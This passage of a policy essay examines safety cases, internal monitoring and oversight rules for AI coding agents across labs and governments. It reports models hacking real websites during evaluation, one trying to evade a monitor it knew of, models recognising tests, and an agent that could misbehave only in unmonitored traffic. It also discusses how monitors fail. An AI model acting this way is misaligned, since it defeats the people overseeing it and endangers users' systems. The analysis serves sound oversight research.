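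Anthropic's argument assumes that the company would notice serious misbehaviour, but it had overlooked 141,006 cases in which a model under evaluation had unintended internet access, including three in which the model hacked real websites. It found them only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This is strong evidence against the claim about coverage, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument.

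METR has reviewed several of these reports. It found in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 conclusion that the risk was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's text. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Reviewers who see only the text can find gaps in the reasoning, but they can't check whether a monitor is connected.

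### Outside tests of monitoring claims

Checking that requires access to the company's systems. In the July exercise at OpenAI, Rein and Kaufman could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They measured coverage and investigated whether agents could disable or subvert the monitoring. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) quotes METR's standard that monitoring must "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from the company's own agents. Neither a high AUROC nor 29 ordinary test cases would show that monitoring meets this standard.

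In November 2026, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposed six claims about monitoring that developers should make and outsiders should test. The first is that monitoring covers every setting in which a company uses its models internally. Others are that the monitors can detect a rogue internal deployment, in which a model runs inside the company without authorisation, and that the company can trust the monitors themselves. Trust is a concern because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a fault in one model may affect both the agent and its monitor.

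These claims match several that the company with the coding agent has to support. But Apollo deliberately leaves out sandboxes and blocking and asks only whether someone would notice an incident and properly disclose it, so a developer could pass every test and still lose the customer data.

Apollo is now testing related claims at OpenAI. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside the company for four months. One claim they will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use. A lack of alarms from the monitors would be limited evidence for this. At 95% coverage and 70% detection, monitors would miss a single attempt 33.5% of the time and all of three independent attempts 3.8% of the time. No alarms would therefore rule out three or more attempts with 95% confidence, but not one or two.

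In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

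METR, Goodfire and the research organisation Transluce will also carry out assessments. Goodfire will examine the models' internal activity, but mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that such evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, someone who does not also sell interpretability tools to the developer would need to check a claim about internal monitoring.

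A four-month pilot also can't show that a monitor will still work after later updates. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment of agent monitoring, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. If models change monthly, a quarterly report would describe a system the developer has already replaced, so the evaluators would need to retest between reports.

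### Where the engineering analogy fails

Engineers normally write safety cases for machines built to a specification, but nobody has a full specification for a coding agent. Mirto and colleagues give "use tools safely" as an example of a goal that is incomplete and depends on context, so two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a deletion violated it. Lee and colleagues add that evaluators often have no ground truth and have to argue instead that a system is no worse than what it replaces. The company could try to show that its agent loses data no more often than its programmers do, but it has probably never measured the programmers' rate. A thousand copies of the agent are also more likely to make the same mistake on the same day than a thousand programmers are.

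The model also changes more often than the machines engineers developed these methods for. When aircraft makers change a design, they can usually work out which parts the change affects. After a model update, though, the company can't assume that any of its earlier measurements of the agent's behaviour are still accurate.

The most fundamental difference is that an agent may respond to being monitored, whereas residue blocks a reactor pipe whether or not there is a sensor nearby. A monitor that covers 95% of traffic covers 95% of unsafe attempts only if those attempts are distributed like the traffic. An agent that could tell which 5% was unmonitored, and misbehaved only there, would reduce both the effective coverage and the 59.9% figure to zero. There is limited evidence that current agents do this deliberately, although GPT-6 Astra sometimes tried to evade a monitor merely because it knew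 one was present.

Random sampling of all traffic would remove the predictable gaps, as Mowshowitz suggests. But if the monitor read only 5% of calls, it would still miss 95% of attempts that take a single command. The company would therefore need both high coverage and gaps that an agent can't predict.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects to AI safety cases in general, arguing that they have bad effects on how developers think and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. The worry is reasonable, because a company trying to show that its agent is safe may stop investigating once it has enough supporting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that engineers recognise this failure as "paper safety", and that a proper safety case is a way to gather evidence about risks throughout development.

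Supporters can also reply that a safety case exposes the analogy's gaps. Because Anthropic wrote down its claims and sampling rates, critics could identify the assumption most of the argument depends on and the traffic the company barely monitors. This reply is convincing as long as outsiders can attack the argument and the company has to respond. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. To avoid this, a company could state in advance which result would make it withdraw the agent, such as the system failing to stop one planted deletion in 29.

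## Who decides today whether an agent may be deployed, and must its internal state be monitored?

A company that wants to deploy a coding agent usually needs nobody's permission, whereas an aircraft maker has to satisfy an authority before an airline may carry passengers in a new design. The developer decides whether to release the model, and the company deploying the agent decides what it may access. Governments rely mostly on disclosure rules, voluntary agreements and powers to intervene afterwards. None of the main rules in the European Union, California or Washington requires anyone to monitor a model's activations, although several require things that are easy to mistake for it, such as event logs, human oversight and incident reports.

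### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the most detailed requirements, but those in Articles 14 and 15 apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include some systems used in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and AI in some products that already have their own safety laws. An ordinary coding agent would usually not count as high-risk, even if it could do great damage, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, not by what they can access.

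Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system in a safe state. The article mentions interpretation tools as an example of what might help, but doesn't otherwise address a model's internals. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against inputs designed to make the system fail, but sets no detection rate for monitors. Another article requires automatic event logs. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs once customers are using it. That data could include probe scores, but a provider could comply without them.

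Articles 14 and 15 do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products (Lewis Silkin, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14 and 15. Article 72 is in a later chapter, but it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are in the delayed sections, so it probably has little practical effect before the same dates.

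Even then, most providers of stand-alone systems will assess their own compliance. National authorities can order a system off the market if they find that it breaks the rules, but they do not approve it first.

The reduced monitorability of OpenAI's new Astra model seems unlikely to be an obstacle for European customers. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* suggests it could be, partly because high-risk systems need logs. But the EU has postponed the logging duty, and a log can record every command an agent runs even if the model writes nothing about why.

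### The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it and can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission can therefore legally stop a deployment, but it does not have to approve one beforehand.

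A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept and commit not to proceed with a model that exceeds that level. They must consider loss of control over a model as well as its misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The code's examples of safeguards include filters on inputs and outputs, gradual release, and emerging techniques for making chains of thought transparent. A signatory could present an activation probe as another emerging technique, but it does not have to monitor activations.

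### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. The state does not approve these documents, and the law gives it no power to block a model's release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

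Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Internal monitoring is meant to reveal this kind of deception. But the law sets no standard for how hard a developer must look for incidents, so a company with a poor monitor will find fewer incidents to report than a company with a good one.

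The law also treats a single incident as catastrophic only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a coding agent deleted one company's customer records, its developer would probably not have to report it under SB 53.

### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

US federal policy is formally voluntary. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework that developers could choose to join. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of the models' hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the part on this framework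 authorises mandatory licensing, and it does not mention monitoring models once they are in use.

Ten days later, the government forced two models off the market by another means, an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by the company, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

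Anthropic understood that the government had learnt of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. The directive gave no details, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account, and the company has a strong interest in playing the matter down. Anthropic also argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow bypass, new releases would essentially halt, since perfect resistance does not appear possible. That argument holds whatever the government knew, because a requirement that no safeguard ever fails would rule out every probe and text monitor in use.

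The department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. In effect, this made monitoring for security risks and malicious use a condition of deployment for one company, but it did not specify whether Anthropic should monitor text or activations.

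OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said that such a process should not become the long-term default, RANE (2026) reports. In August, the White House reviewed its draft framework with several companies but had no plans to publish it, according to Fortune (2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

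The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. A legal analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute. Both can be right, because export controls have their own legal basis. If foreign access is banned, a developer that cannot reliably tell foreign users from American ones has to withdraw its system from everyone. That risk gives it good reason to join a voluntary review.

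Secret standards are a practical problem as well as a matter of principle, because a developer cannot build a safety case to meet a standard it has not read. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company must have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses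 them independently, and a committee of independent directors oversees both.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although its text allows that laws might follow. In December the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

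The accord goes further than the June order because it covers alignment, so it applies to misbehaviour by the model as well as misuse. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies are to monitor alignment "around critical areas". They can do this by reading text. Companies also write their own minimum standards, and the auditor assesses whether the controls operate as intended, so a company that intends to monitor only a small sample of its agents' sessions could pass.

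| Rule | Who can stop a deployment under it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | National authorities, usually after release | Human oversight, logs, data on performance in use |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | European Commission | Risk assessment and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Published framework, model reports, incident reports |
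| June 2026 executive order | Nobody | Nothing, since participation is voluntary |
| Export controls, as applied to Anthropic | Commerce Department | Detection of security risks, reports of malicious activity |
| September 2026 accord (voluntary) | The company itself | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment, outside audit |

A company could use internal monitoring towards several of these requirements, but could also meet all of them without it.

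### Rules that developers set for themselves

The law leaves so much to developers that their own release rules matter more than most of it. OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation before staff may use a model like Astra internally, and a bad result blocks that use. This evaluation comes earlier than any government review, but it tests behaviour, so it becomes less useful as models get better at recognising tests.

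OpenAI has also said, in effect, that it would hold back further scaling if its confidence in monitoring fell too far. The Stack quotes it as saying that it will "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. The quoted statement gives no number for the limit, so nobody outside the company could tell when OpenAI had reached it. The exception is also broad, because either internal monitoring or a better set of behavioural tests might count as a new way to show alignment.

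Tomek Korbak of OpenAI called chain-of-thought monitoring a core part of the company's strategy against misalignment, with "no good substitute now". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. About a day later, OpenAI announced that it was rolling Astra out. Pachocki was writing about future scaling, so the rollout did not strictly contradict him, but it shows that a general warning does little to constrain the next release. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on self-improving AI, proposed that companies agree on shared limits for monitorability. This would remove a company's main excuse for crossing its own limit, which is that a competitor will do so anyway.

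Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a safeguard against deception, but only until the model could reason effectively in ways that a monitor could not follow. After that, the company expected to need further safeguards, which it left to research. This is a clearer trigger for moving beyond the safeguard than OpenAI's, but neither company has an agreed replacement.

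Customers can do little to replace a developer's monitoring. When UK AISI tested Astra through the interface ordinary users get, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks, so a company supervising its agent by reading those summaries would have had few to read.

### Staged permission in Utah

Utah has tried a different approach in a state-approved pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the system's decisions after it has made them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

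Reviews of this kind can show that errors are fairly uncommon. If physicians find no mistakes in 100 cases, they can be 95% confident that the system makes mistakes in fewer than 3% of cases. After 500 cases without a mistake, that limit falls to 0.6%. Rarer faults would probably go unnoticed. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first 100 cases. If physicians then check 20 cases a week, they would need about 50 weeks on average to find one.

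The pilot is tolerable at these error rates because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake can do. The physicians do not need access to its internal state, because they can compare each prescription with the patient's symptoms.

A company could follow the same plan for a coding agent. Staff would approve the first 100 deletions before they run, review the next 400 while the files are still in a holding area, and then check a sample of later ones. The second stage works only for actions that someone can undo. If the agent has already emailed out a password, reviewing the email the next morning does not help. The count would also have to restart with each new model. The first stage depends on staff refusing dangerous deletions, and the people approving commands in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of the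 dangerous ones they saw.

### Should readable internals be a condition of deployment?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for urgency in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He expected AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. The essay describes a future examination, like a brain scan, that could reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. It could serve as an independent check on training because developers would not train on its results. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

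Amodei's essay asked governments for light rules that would make companies disclose their safety practices, including their use of interpretability, and for export controls on chips to allow more time. It did not propose banning models that fail such a scan. Its forecast of what agents would be able to do has held up well, but interpretability tools have not kept pace. Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped treating full explanation as its main aim in December 2025, and Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team did the same a year later. If a legislature had made the 2027 goal a condition of release, that rule would now be holding back every leading model, including Anthropic's.

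Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that the goal is achievable. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), they argue that a large network is a complex system whose behaviour may not reduce to parts a person can follow. An explanation short enough to understand would have to leave out most of what a model with hundreds of billions of weights does. They also point to methods, including sparse autoencoders, that attracted excitement and then disappointed. They would rather work from the top down, looking for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, without tracing the underlying mechanism.

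This is a strong argument against requiring developers to explain their models, but it does not count against internal monitoring, because a probe is itself a top-down method. Someone who accepts everything Hendrycks and Hiscott say could still support a law requiring probes on every agent, as long as they did not treat a clean result as proof that a model is safe. The evidence on missed deception already rules out treating it as proof.

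Others think regulators should look only at results, as they supposedly do with medicines. Doctors used lithium and general anaesthetics for decades without knowing exactly how they worked. On this view, if trials can justify using a drug whose mechanism is unclear, a long, clean record should be able to justify deploying an agent.

The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, because a drug cannot recognise a clinical trial and act differently in it. In nearly every run of one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test. The tablet on sale is also chemically the same as the one in the trial, while an agent's model may change every month. Regulators also consider what a drug does inside the body. Before a company may give a new drug to people, it normally has to study the drug's effects on cells and animals, and during trials doctors test blood and liver function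 as well as asking patients whether they feel better. They do this because internal signs can appear before the harm does. On this reading, the medical example supports monitoring an agent's internal state, but not a requirement to understand it fully.

Those who want to judge by results still have a good reply to Amodei, which is that internal evidence can add to a record of results but cannot replace it. A probe's score means something only after researchers have checked it against known cases of misbehaviour, just as a blood test is useful because doctors have compared its readings with what later happened to patients.

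A middle view is that safety requirements should grow with an agent's autonomy and with how hard its actions are to undo. Older industries already work this way. The reliability they require depends on the hazard, and EASA's guidance bases how much a system must explain on what the system is used for. Suppose one agent suggests 50 code changes a day and a programmer reads each of them. Another takes 5,000 actions a day unattended, and 1% of them, or 50, are irreversible. A company deploying the second agent should have to provide much more evidence that it is safe. The company could add internal monitoring. It could also keep backups that make 45 of the 50 actions reversible, which is easier to verify.

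The middle view has two weaknesses. The first follows from Amodei's argument. Requirements that increase with autonomy could come late if capabilities jump, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test that nobody would have classed as a deployment. The second follows from Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument. The most capable agents would need the most internal evidence, but better probes might still miss misbehaviour that nobody has yet seen and labelled.

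The difficulty is smaller if a rule specifies what a monitor has to detect and leaves the method open. A regulator could require a company to stop a set share of imitation dangerous actions, planted as tests, in time, whether by reading activations, text or both. A rule that named a particular probe would be worse than no rule if it led developers to train their models until that probe stopped reacting. An agent that failed the test could keep working if a person approved each action that matters, as with the Utah system in its first 100 cases.
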